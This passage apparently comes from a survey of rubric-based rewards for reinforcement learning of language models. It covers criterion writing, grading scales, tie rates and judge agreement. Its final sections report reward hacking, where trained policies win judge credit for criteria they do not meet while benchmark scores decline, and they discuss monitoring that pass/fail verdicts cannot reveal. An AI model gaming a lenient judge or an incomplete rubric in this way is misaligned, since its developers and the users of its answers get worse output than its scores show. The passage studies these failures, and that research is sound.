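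Removing negative criteria had different effects in the two projects. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench score stayed at 37.2% when they removed the pitfalls. In the other project, removing negative criteria lowered agreement on search results by 6.5 points, more than any other change to the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a language model can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make. The ambiguous wording of their pitfalls may also have contributed.

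### Expert rubrics and reference answers

Experts can write the criteria themselves. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), specialists in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics wrote an average of 18 criteria per prompt, and annotators wrote about 10 for everyday prompts. This takes a lot of work, and even a careful rubric leaves things out. One rubric for detecting carbon dioxide rewarded any mention of limewater turning milky, so a response that added an irrelevant fact about acids got full marks.

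One remedy is to add criteria during training. A language model compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier one, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into about eight new criteria per prompt. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics written by experts. The error in the policy's update is provably at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so finding the criteria with the most weight matters more than finding them all.

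Experts can guide a whole training run by grading a small sample if a judge then applies their criteria. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers reduced the explanations to four weighted criteria, such as whether a rewrite keeps the user's intent, and a judge applied these throughout training. The share of GRPO groups with any difference in reward was 44%, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, and the share of questions whose answer appeared in the top three search results rose by up to 6%. The runs differed only in the reward, but the new reward also included a graded measure of search quality, so the gain can't be credited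 to the rubric alone.

Having a language model write a rubric from a reference answer is often cheaper than paying an expert to write one. Rubrics written this way led to a HealthBench score of 35.9%, against 34.8% for rubrics written by people. The gap is too small to show that the model writes better rubrics, but experts who have already written good answers may not need to write criteria too.

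### Deriving criteria from preferences

Most existing datasets have neither reference answers nor expert rubrics, only pairs of responses with a preferred one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, use these pairs as follows:

1. A language model reads a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, and writes criteria that explain the choice. Some are hard rules that the prompt states, such as a length limit, and others are general principles, such as a consistent tone.
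2. The same model judges the pair using its rubric. If it picks the wrong response, the researchers discard the rubric.
3. One 8-billion-parameter model learns to write such rubrics from the prompt alone, and another learns to compare two responses using a rubric.

In *RLBFF*, the criteria come from reasons annotators wrote down. Here a language model guesses the reasons, and the filter checks only that they lead to the recorded choice. If that choice is wrong, a rubric that justifies it still passes. For the science and medical prompts, two reward models rather than people picked the better response, so the models' biases can reappear in the criteria.

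The resulting system, Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1 on a collection of reward-model tests, compared with 61.7 for RM-R1, the best baseline of similar size, and 57.7 for Rubric-RM's base model without training. The 8.4-point lead over RM-R1 is weak evidence for rubrics themselves, because RM-R1 had a different base model and different training data, and the researchers did not train a judge on the same pairs without rubrics. The lead was 19.8 points (76.1 against 56.3) on FollowBench, which tests whether responses obey several constraints at once, but only 1.8 points on human preferences from HelpSteer3. Rubrics seem to help most when the prompt contains explicit requirements that a judge might otherwise overlook.

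Rubric-RM trains its rubric writer and judge separately, so the writer gets no feedback on which criteria the judge can use. Rubric-ARM, introduced by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trains the two models in turns. While the writer stays fixed, the judge is rewarded for picking the preferred response and for addressing every criterion. Then the judge stays fixed, and the writer receives a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred response and 0 if not, so people don't have to label rubrics as good or bad.

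This raised the average from 70.1 to 74.8 with the same base model. Training the writer first in each round lowered the average to 72.4. A judge that can't yet use a good rubric gives the writer an unreliable signal, and the researchers also found that the writer's updates are noisier early in training. Without the reward for addressing every criterion, the average was 72.6.

To train a policy with GRPO, Xu and colleagues had the judge compare each response with a fixed reference response, in both orders. The reward is the share of the two comparisons that the new response wins, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The policy's average score on instruction-following and chat tests rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 provided the reward. Rubric-ARM was also faster, even though it uses two models. It took 34 seconds for 100 comparisons, while RM-R1 took 260, because a short rubric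 replaced a long chain of reasoning. Again, though, RM-R1 differs in its base model and data. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) later adapted the alternating method to a judge that scores one response at a time.

### Comparisons that change only the reward

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) provides better-matched evidence. A language model read responses of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways they could fail. A 72-billion-parameter judge model then scored two new responses on every item, with help from small programs for requirements such as a word count. The higher-scoring response became the preferred one in a training pair.

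The policy learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable without a separate reinforcement learning stage. All the policies below started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used prompts from the same source, and differed only in the choice of preferred response. IFEval and InFoBench test precise instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general requests. The last two columns are win rates adjusted for style or length, as Liu and colleagues reprint them.

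| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |

The checklist improved the same judge on all four tests, by 3.4 to 8.0 points. This supports the finding in *Rubrics as Rewards* that criteria help a judge. The claim in the title is only partly true, because the Skywork reward model did better on both tests of general requests. A checklist written from the instructions covers what the user asked for. A reward model has also learned what people tend to like in a response, and some of that may be hard to put in a list.

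*C2*, by Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), also keeps the preference data fixed. For each of 5,000 preferences, a base model writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair of responses with and without each one. Suppose it gives the right response a probability of 0.6 without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 0.8 counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 0.3 counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 counts as neither, because the model still picks the right response. The rubric writer learns to produce helpful rubrics, while the judge learns to recognise misleading ones and, when it finds one, judges the pair again without it.

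The baseline is a reward model that reasons before its verdict and learned from the same 5,000 preferences without rubrics. These are averages over four reward-model benchmarks:

| | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| no rubric | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| rubrics from the untrained base model | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |
| rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model | 70.4 | 78.4 |

Untrained rubrics lowered accuracy for the weaker base model and barely changed it for the stronger one. GPT-5 graded Qwen3's rubrics on 300 hard pairs. The judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a highly graded one and 49.3% with a poorly graded one. A bad rubric can therefore be worse than none, although the contrast is exaggerated because GPT-5's grade depended partly on how well a rubric separated the chosen response from the rejected one.

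C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens per judgment as the baseline. When Kawabata and Sugawara matched the compute by letting the baseline judge each pair several times and take a majority vote, C2 still led by two to three points. Using C2 for DPO also produced better policies, with AlpacaEval scores 6.0 points higher for Tulu 3 and 2.7 points higher for Qwen3. The training data was not fully matched, because C2 learned from about 14,000 examples built from the 5,000 preferences, while the baseline learned from the preferences without rubrics. Even so, C2's average gain of three to four points is the best evidence here that rubrics can improve a trained reward model.

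The strongest claim for rubrics is a theoretical argument against scalar rewards, and it applies to rubrics too. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* concludes that scalar rewards fail in practice because of an unavoidable theoretical limit. It cites a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true reward exists that the set doesn't capture at all. A rubric is also a finite set of criteria, and its verdicts are combined into a single number before GRPO uses them to train the policy. The separate verdicts can help the judge and help a developer find errors, but they aren't passed to the policy.

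None of these experiments compares a reward model trained on a rubric's verdicts with the same rubric used directly as the reward. That comparison would show whether, as Mu and colleagues suspect, something is lost when a model learns to imitate the verdicts.

### Trained reward models and rubrics side by side

According to *Auto-Rubric* (2025), the basic difference between a Bradley-Terry model and a rubric is that the model stores preferences in a network's weights and the rubric stores them as text. Developers can read and edit the text, but they can't improve it by following a gradient, because small numerical changes to a sentence have no meaning. Methods that learn rubrics therefore have to generate candidate rubrics and test them.

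A single score can make it hard to tell which quality decided a judgment. *Open Rubric System* (2026) avoids this by leaving the judge untrained and putting the principles in text that anyone can change. But checking each criterion separately adds work during training. In the setup of *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard judge writes a separate answer for every criterion. With 16 responses per prompt and the average of 7.5 criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards*, that is 120 answers per prompt, compared with 16 for implicit aggregation. As an alternative, *Small Language Models as Judges* uses a simple classifier to read the probability of "yes" from the judge's internal state, so the judge doesn't have to write anything.

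Rubrics can also go out of date. *Rubricon* (2026) points out that researchers seldom test whether a model's rubrics still work on responses from later, stronger models. A rubric that separates today's good responses from bad ones may give full marks to every response from a better policy, so they would all tie.

Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM and C2 combine the two approaches by training a judge on preferences and giving it a rubric as input. The table compares the pure forms and notes where these hybrids differ.

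| | Reward model trained on verdicts | Rubric used as the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Where human judgment enters | in verdicts or comparisons on thousands of sample responses | in the criteria and weights, or in the reference answers or preferences behind them |
| Who gives the verdict during training | the reward model, which predicts what people would say | a judge that reads the criteria, usually a general language model |
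| What is learned | the weights of a network | often nothing; in rule-based rewards, about 20 weights; in the hybrids, a rubric writer and a judge |
| What a developer can inspect | one score, or in *RLBFF* one score for a named criterion | the criteria, and with explicit aggregation every verdict and weight |
| Cost | many labels beforehand, then one quick score per response | few or no labels, but a rubric for each prompt and up to one judge call per criterion for each response |
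| What happens on a new prompt | the model scores it at once, less reliably if it is unlike the training data | someone or something must write a new rubric, because general criteria work less well |

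## How many grades a judge should give each criterion

A developer who uses a rubric as the reward also has to choose which verdicts the judge can return. For the criterion "the dose conversion is correct", the judge might return "met" or "unmet", have "partially met" as a third option, or give a rating from 0 to 10. With more grades, the judge can separate small errors from serious ones, but it also has more boundaries between grades that it may apply inconsistently.

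Researchers have compared grading scales by measuring how well judges agree with people on each scale and by training policies on the verdicts. Judges seem to agree with people best when they use two grades, but the training results slightly favour using more.

### Agreement on two grades and on three

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues for binary verdicts based on tests of AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts, and three systems answered every prompt. Nine annotators and three language-model judges then graded the reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

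Agreement, measured by macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores (precision and recall combined) of the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

These two ranges are not directly comparable, partly because chance agreement differs. If all verdicts are equally common, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. Rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 turns the average scores of 0.73 and 0.55 into about 0.46 and 0.32, which shrinks the gap from 0.19 to 0.14. This correction is rough because real verdicts are not equally common.

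A bigger problem is that the researchers made the binary verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This can raise agreement without any change in what the judge does. Here are 100 invented verdicts:

| Annotators' verdict | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfied (50) | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| partially satisfied (20) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| not satisfied (30) | 5 | 8 | 17 |

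In *ResearchRubrics*, macro F1 is 0.54 with three verdicts and 0.75 after merging the lower two. Merging erases the 14 of 39 disagreements that were between "partially" and "not", and drops the middle verdict's F1 of 0.29 from the average. These figures suggest that judges and people disagree most about the middle verdict, but they don't show that a judge would be more accurate if asked only for "yes" or "no".

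The three systems scored 67.7%, 66.4% and 56.6% with partial credit and 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7% without it, so their order stayed the same. This supports the claim that the middle grade adds little when a developer ranks a few systems by their averages over 101 prompts. The judge's task is harder in GRPO, where it must separate several responses to one prompt by the same model.

The wording of the criteria affected agreement as much as the number of grades did. Adding short examples to the criteria raised binary agreement by one to three points, while having a language model expand and rephrase them lowered it by about 20 points.

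*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, to compare results across scales. It avoids exact accuracy because chance accuracy depends on the number of levels. Exact accuracy was also misleading on one of the paper's datasets, a sample of HelpSteer2 ratings. Three language-model judges matched people's grades 39% to 55% of the time, while always predicting one fixed grade was right 60% of the time.

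On all seven datasets with ordered grades, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. On HelpSteer2, for example, the weighted kappa was 0.66 among judges and 0.31 between judges and people. The judges also gave lower grades than people on average in six of the seven datasets. The judges may agree with one another about where each grade begins but differ from people. If so, two judges agreeing on a grade is weak evidence that the grade is right.

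### The study that favours a 0–5 scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three rating scales. Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored the same 150 items on all three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, including sentence similarity, toxicity and summary quality. The researchers measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the scores match. If a judge always scored one point below people, an ordinary correlation would be perfect, but the intraclass correlation would be below 1.

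| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The result is less informative about the number of grades than the title suggests. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale to isolate the effect of the numerical range, so a rater could express the same judgment as 3.5 out of 5 or 7 out of 10. They did not test a yes-or-no scale or one limited to whole numbers.

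The advantage over the 0–100 scale is also small, at 0.013, while an agreement of 0.85 measured on 150 items has a margin of error of about 0.04 or 0.05. The best scale varied by benchmark. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, agreement was 0.570 on the 0–10 scale and 0.517 on the 0–5 scale, although each benchmark contributed only 25 items.

Agreement between people and models depended more on the type of task than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for sentence similarity but only 0.582 for summaries, which are the kind of open-ended writing developers most need a judge for.

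### What agreement leaves out about training

GRPO only compares answers to the same question, eight at a time, whereas agreement studies pool responses to many different prompts. A judge can do well in such a study by giving high scores to answers to easy questions and low scores to answers to hard ones, even if it can't tell apart eight answers to the same question.

A judge can also agree less with people without changing the policy's update. If it gives every response to a prompt one point less than people would, GRPO removes the difference by subtracting the group's average. Errors that differ between responses to the same prompt do change the update, but a pooled agreement score doesn't distinguish them from a constant offset.

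Agreement studies also use a fixed set of responses. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that a judge's errors only add noise to such a test, whereas in training any systematic error becomes an incentive for the policy. A scale can therefore agree well with people on the responses in the study and still be easy for a policy to exploit.

### How verdicts produce ties

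More grades might help training mainly by reducing ties. A rubric with four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allows 16 patterns of verdicts but only five rewards: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Six patterns give 0.5, so a response with the right dose but a confusing layout can tie with one that has the wrong dose but a clear layout. With n equally weighted criteria and g evenly spaced grades, the number of possible rewards is n(g − 1) + 1. Four criteria allow nine rewards with three grades and 41 with 11 grades, such as whole-number ratings from 0 to 10.

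*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures ties in two ways. The tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group that have identical rewards, averaged over groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward.

Their example is a group of eight responses in which six earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. Six equal responses form 15 of the group's 28 pairs, so the tie rate is 53.6%. The policy can still learn from this group because the rewards are not all equal. GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of +0.47, the seventh −0.28 and the last −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the last response but doesn't learn which of the six is best. If the six are equally good, this is the right outcome, because separating them would reward a difference that doesn't matter.

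Developers can reduce ties without adding grades by weighting criteria unequally, writing longer rubrics, or computing a continuous reward from the judge's probability of "yes", as *RLBFF* does with its log-odds reward. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model from educational testing to estimate a response's overall quality from the verdicts. The model also estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones, so two responses that meet the same number of criteria can earn different rewards. A policy trained with these rewards scored 1.7 points higher on average across four datasets than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

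Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, also kept binary verdicts. They changed the formula that combines the verdicts, and they removed prompts with fewer than four criteria because short rubrics tend to give every response a similar reward. Accuracy on 500 heart-related questions rose from 36.2% before training to 39.6% with the usual weighted average and to 50.2% with the new formula.

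They credit a bonus that grows with the length of the rubric. But all responses to a prompt share one rubric, and GRPO cancels any factor that multiplies their rewards equally, so the bonus can help only if it changes the relative spacing between rewards. Whatever the explanation, the choice of formula made a difference of more than ten points when the kind of verdict stayed the same.

### Training on true-or-false verdicts and on ratings

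For the most direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies on medical and science questions. On each criterion, the judge gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, and the rest of the set-up stayed the same. They did this with a judge of 3 billion parameters and one of 20 billion. A larger model then graded the trained policies on two test sets per subject, for 16 comparisons in all. The table gives the average scores as percentages:

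| Policy and test set | 3B judge, true/false | 3B judge, 0–10 | 20B judge, true/false | 20B judge, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HealthBench | 14.0 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RaR-Medicine | 26.6 | 25.5 | 28.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ResearchQA | 37.1 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RaR-Science | 30.2 | 33.3 | 33.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HealthBench | 26.0 | 25.2 | 26.1 | 26.9 |
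| Qwen3-1.7B, RaR-Medicine | 31.3 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ResearchQA | 55.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RaR-Science | 51.6 | 50.5 | 52.2 | 52.0 |

Ratings won 10 of the 16 comparisons, seven of eight with the larger judge and three of eight with the smaller one. The average gain with the larger judge was 1.1 points. If the two formats were equally good, ratings would win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons about 23% of the time, and at least seven of eight about 4% of the time. The comparisons were not independent, because each policy took two tests, so the evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Ratings also won three of four comparisons with 7-billion-parameter models as both policy and judge.

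A capable judge can probably benefit somewhat from nine extra grades, while a weak judge may only add noise with them. However, the better policies did not come from more accurate judgments. Zhang and colleagues used the verdicts of three stronger models as the reference, and the larger judge matched them less closely with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts in all four settings.

Accuracy means something different for each format, the same problem as in *ResearchRubrics*. If the reference is 8, a rating of 7 counts as 90% correct, while a wrong true-or-false verdict counts as 0%. The repeatability measure works the same way. Ratings looked more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but a judge that rates the same response 7 on one call and 8 on the next scores 90%, even though GRPO would treat the one-point difference as real.

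### Whether fewer ties explain the gain

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings trained better policies because they produced fewer ties. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven. But only 3% to 8% of groups were uniform under true-or-false verdicts, so few groups lacked any signal. Any benefit would have to come mostly from separating responses within groups that already had some differences.

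Another result in the same paper counts against the explanation. In one medical setting, the researchers had the larger judge give its true-or-false verdicts without writing a critique. The tie rate rose from 35% to 69%, and the uniformity rate from 6% to 39%. The trained policy still did just as well, scoring 26.2 on HealthBench and 32.3 on RaR-Medicine, compared with 26.1 and 32.1 when the judge wrote critiques. The tie figures cover only the first 80 steps of one run, but if ties did much harm, losing the signal from a third of the groups should have lowered the scores somewhat.

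*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar test on a 4-billion-parameter policy that answers medical questions. The researchers sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and had the judge give each group one verdict, either pass/fail or one of four levels of credit. On physician-written criteria not used in training, the policy trained with pass/fail verdicts scored 36.8 and the one trained with four levels scored 36.3. On HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, they scored 35.0 and 35.1. The standard deviations over three runs ranged from 0.9 to 2.7, so the extra levels made no detectable difference.

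When the researchers merged everything into a single pass-or-fail verdict, all the responses in a group got the same reward in about two thirds of the GRPO groups. Even with so many ties, the score on the physicians' criteria hardly changed (36.9), and the other score fell by only 1.5 points, to 33.5.

In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria led to steady improvement and the best test results, while a reward based on a Likert rating tended to be noisy. The two rewards differ both in the number of grades and in whether the judgment is divided into criteria. The comparison supports using criteria, but it is only weak evidence about how many grades each criterion should have.

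### Rules that use the middle grade

A middle grade also lets a developer treat a partial success as a separate case. Yu and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images. When no program can check a criterion, a judge grades it 0, 0.5 or 1. Their formula sets the reward to 0 if a response fails one essential criterion or partly meets two. A response that partly meets one essential criterion keeps its reward. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a developer would have to treat that response as a complete failure or a complete success.

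Before applying this rule, they stretch the scores on each criterion within each group. This is meant for criteria that a program scores on a continuous scale, such as how closely a transcription matches the original text, where a transcription with one mistake and one with ten can both score above 0.9. If the scores in a group run from 0.91 to 0.99 and the passing threshold is below 0.91, the formula spreads them from 0.5 to 1.

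The two steps can interact badly. A response that scores 0.91 on two essential criteria but is the lowest in its group on both ends up with 0.5 on each and earns nothing. The full method beat training with a checker alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks, but this gain comes from many changes at once.

### Giving the verdict before the critique

Judges usually write a critique before giving a verdict, on the theory that explaining first improves the judgment. Zhang and colleagues compared this order with the reverse order and with a verdict alone, using true-or-false verdicts. Giving the verdict first produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons, and in every comparison with the smaller judge. They suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, a mistake in the critique may lead it to the wrong verdict.

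This explains why giving the verdict before the critique can beat giving it after, but not why it should beat giving a verdict alone. A language model writes from left to right, so a critique that follows the verdict can't change it. The two set-ups differ only in their instructions, one of which tells the judge to explain its verdict afterwards. That instruction might make the judge more careful, or the difference might be chance. With the larger judge, verdict-first beat verdict-only in five of eight comparisons, close to even.

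*Text2Grad* found the opposite order useful because GPT-4o marked phrases more accurately after writing an explanation. But GPT-4o is far more capable than a 3-billion-parameter judge, and finding the faulty phrase in a response is harder than checking one criterion. A developer with a small judge can easily test both orders.

Judging all criteria in one call, which saves money, affected ties more than the order did. With the smaller judge on science questions, it raised the uniformity rate from 5% to 25% for one policy and from 3% to 34% for the other. That judge also became more likely to answer "true", especially for criteria in roughly the first half of the list.

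### What a pass-or-fail verdict hides

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, gives a different reason for a third grade, which is that it helps a developer notice when training changes the responses in unwanted ways. The argument treats each verdict as a hidden score that the judge compares with a cutoff. Suppose a criterion counts as met from 60 points and as partially met from 40. Training then changes the policy so that every score moves 1.5 times as far from 60 as before:

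| Score before | Score after | Pass or fail, before and after | Three grades, before | Three grades, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | fail | unmet | unmet |
| 45 | 37.5 | fail | partially met | unmet |
| 55 | 52.5 | fail | partially met | partially met |
| 70 | 75 | pass | met | met |
| 80 | 90 | pass | met | met |

The failing responses have become worse and the passing ones better, but no pass-or-fail verdict has changed. With three grades, one response drops from "partially met" to "unmet".

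Across many responses, the stretch changes how often each grade occurs. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. After the stretch, the mean is 45 and the standard deviation is 30. In both cases, 31% of responses pass, because the cutoff of 60 is half a standard deviation above the mean. But the share graded "partially met" falls from 38% to 26%, and the share graded "unmet" rises from 31% to 43%.

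Cole proves that under this bell-curve (Gaussian) assumption, a third grade always makes such a stretch detectable. The pass rate gives only the number of standard deviations between the upper cutoff and the mean, and many combinations of mean and standard deviation fit that number. A third grade adds a second cutoff, which gives a second distance. The cutoffs are 20 points apart, so if they are one standard deviation apart, the standard deviation is 20, and the mean follows. A fourth grade doesn't make any further stretching detectable. Adding more criteria doesn't help if the verdicts are pass-or-fail, because each criterion can stretch around its own cutoff without affecting how often the criteria pass or fail together.

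To see how many responses this would take, Cole fitted the model to a judge's verdicts on seven criteria for answers to mathematics (MATH) and science (SciBench) problems, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. Pass-or-fail verdicts revealed none of the 14 stretches. With three grades and 1,024 responses, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time. These detection rates are upper limits, because the test was given the distributions of scores before and after the change, which a real monitor would have to estimate.

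### What stays hidden on any scale

Scores can still move within a grade without changing any verdict. A more serious problem is that even exact scores may not separate a real improvement from a change in style. Cole assumes that all criteria partly reflect a common factor, such as general competence, to different degrees. Suppose a real improvement raises the soundness score by 0.8 and the presentation score by 0.5. If a flattering or confident style happens to raise them by the same amounts, we can't tell the two changes apart from the scores.

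To illustrate this, Cole constructed two imaginary policies for the mathematics problems. Their implied accuracy differed by 18 points, yet each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades on the seven criteria occurred equally often under both. Distinguishing them would require outside evidence, such as known answers or a person reading the responses. Four searches through actual training data found no natural example of a harmful change that stayed completely hidden, so it is unclear how often ordinary training would produce one.

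The common-factor model also failed on HealthBench. If it held, ordinary improvement would move the criteria together predictably. But its predictions of how often each grade would occur had an error of 0.142, compared with 0.106 for assuming no change. On the mathematics problems, the model did better, with an error of 0.119 compared with 0.322. Cole suggests that clinical tasks are so varied that a policy improves on particular criteria rather than on all of them together.

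Because of this failure, a monitor of this kind could not distinguish ordinary improvement from something suspicious on medical conversations, where developers often use rubrics. The failure doesn't affect the proof about a third grade, which assumes bell-shaped scores but no common factor.

The proof also requires the cutoffs to stay fixed, but during training they appeared to drift by more than sampling error could explain. Adding grades would add more cutoffs to keep stable. The middle grade is informative only if the judge uses it often enough. The judge gave it in about 17% of verdicts overall, but in only 7% for one criterion.

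Cole recommends recording at least three grades and rewarding them with 0, 0.5 and 1, but did not compare policies trained on two grades with policies trained on three. The monitoring argument supports only recording the extra grades, because a developer can have the judge report three grades, log them, and still give the optimiser a 1 for "met" and a 0 for the rest.

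## How models exploit rubric rewards

A policy can change in ways that the verdicts don't show. The verdicts can also become more favorable while the responses get worse, which is a form of reward hacking. With a rubric, this hacking has two sources. The judge may credit a response for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters, even if every verdict is correct. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately.

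Suppose a parent asks how to give a child a liquid medicine, and the rubric checks whether a response gives the correct dose, explains how to measure it, and says what to do about a missed dose. Response A gives the correct dose and explains what to do about a missed one, but its only advice on measuring is "measure the dose carefully". Response B meets all three criteria, then adds that parents can stir the medicine into a full bottle of milk. This is bad advice because a child who doesn't finish the milk won't get the full dose.

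| Criterion | Weight | A, judge's verdict | A, correct verdict | B, judge's verdict | B, correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives the correct dose | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| says to use an oral syringe, not a kitchen spoon | 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| explains what to do about a missed dose | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A more accurate judge would lower A's reward but still give B full marks. Only a new criterion could lower B's reward.

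### Credit for criteria the response does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science prompts, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model, in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges' verdicts. On the policy's responses before GRPO training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

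The researchers then examined what the policy gained from training. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

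Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points on medical prompts, so the problem is not limited to small policies.

This share can rise even if the policy isn't learning to fool the judge, because the judge's random mistakes make up more of the new credit as real improvements run out. The HealthBench scores are better evidence of harm. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316.

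Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of them, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it treated something unstated as if the response had stated it, as with Response A's "measure the dose carefully". In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions.

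*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested how much a judge's credit depends on the content a criterion requires. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit, deleting everything that met the criterion and leaving only general statements. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82% of the cases where it had credited the full response, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general statements instead, these rates were 93% and 95%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the rates by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than deleting the general statements did.

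A developer can avoid many of these errors by choosing a better judge, which need not be large. The open-weight GPT-OSS-20B agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 90% of medical criteria and 91% of science criteria. The panel is only a stand-in for experts, though. On separate responses that medical and science experts graded, its members reached a macro-F1 of 79 to 81, compared with 76 and 75 for GPT-4o mini.

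Running such a panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so that score gave no warning when GPT-4o mini was the judge.

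### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the untrained policy with the one trained using GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

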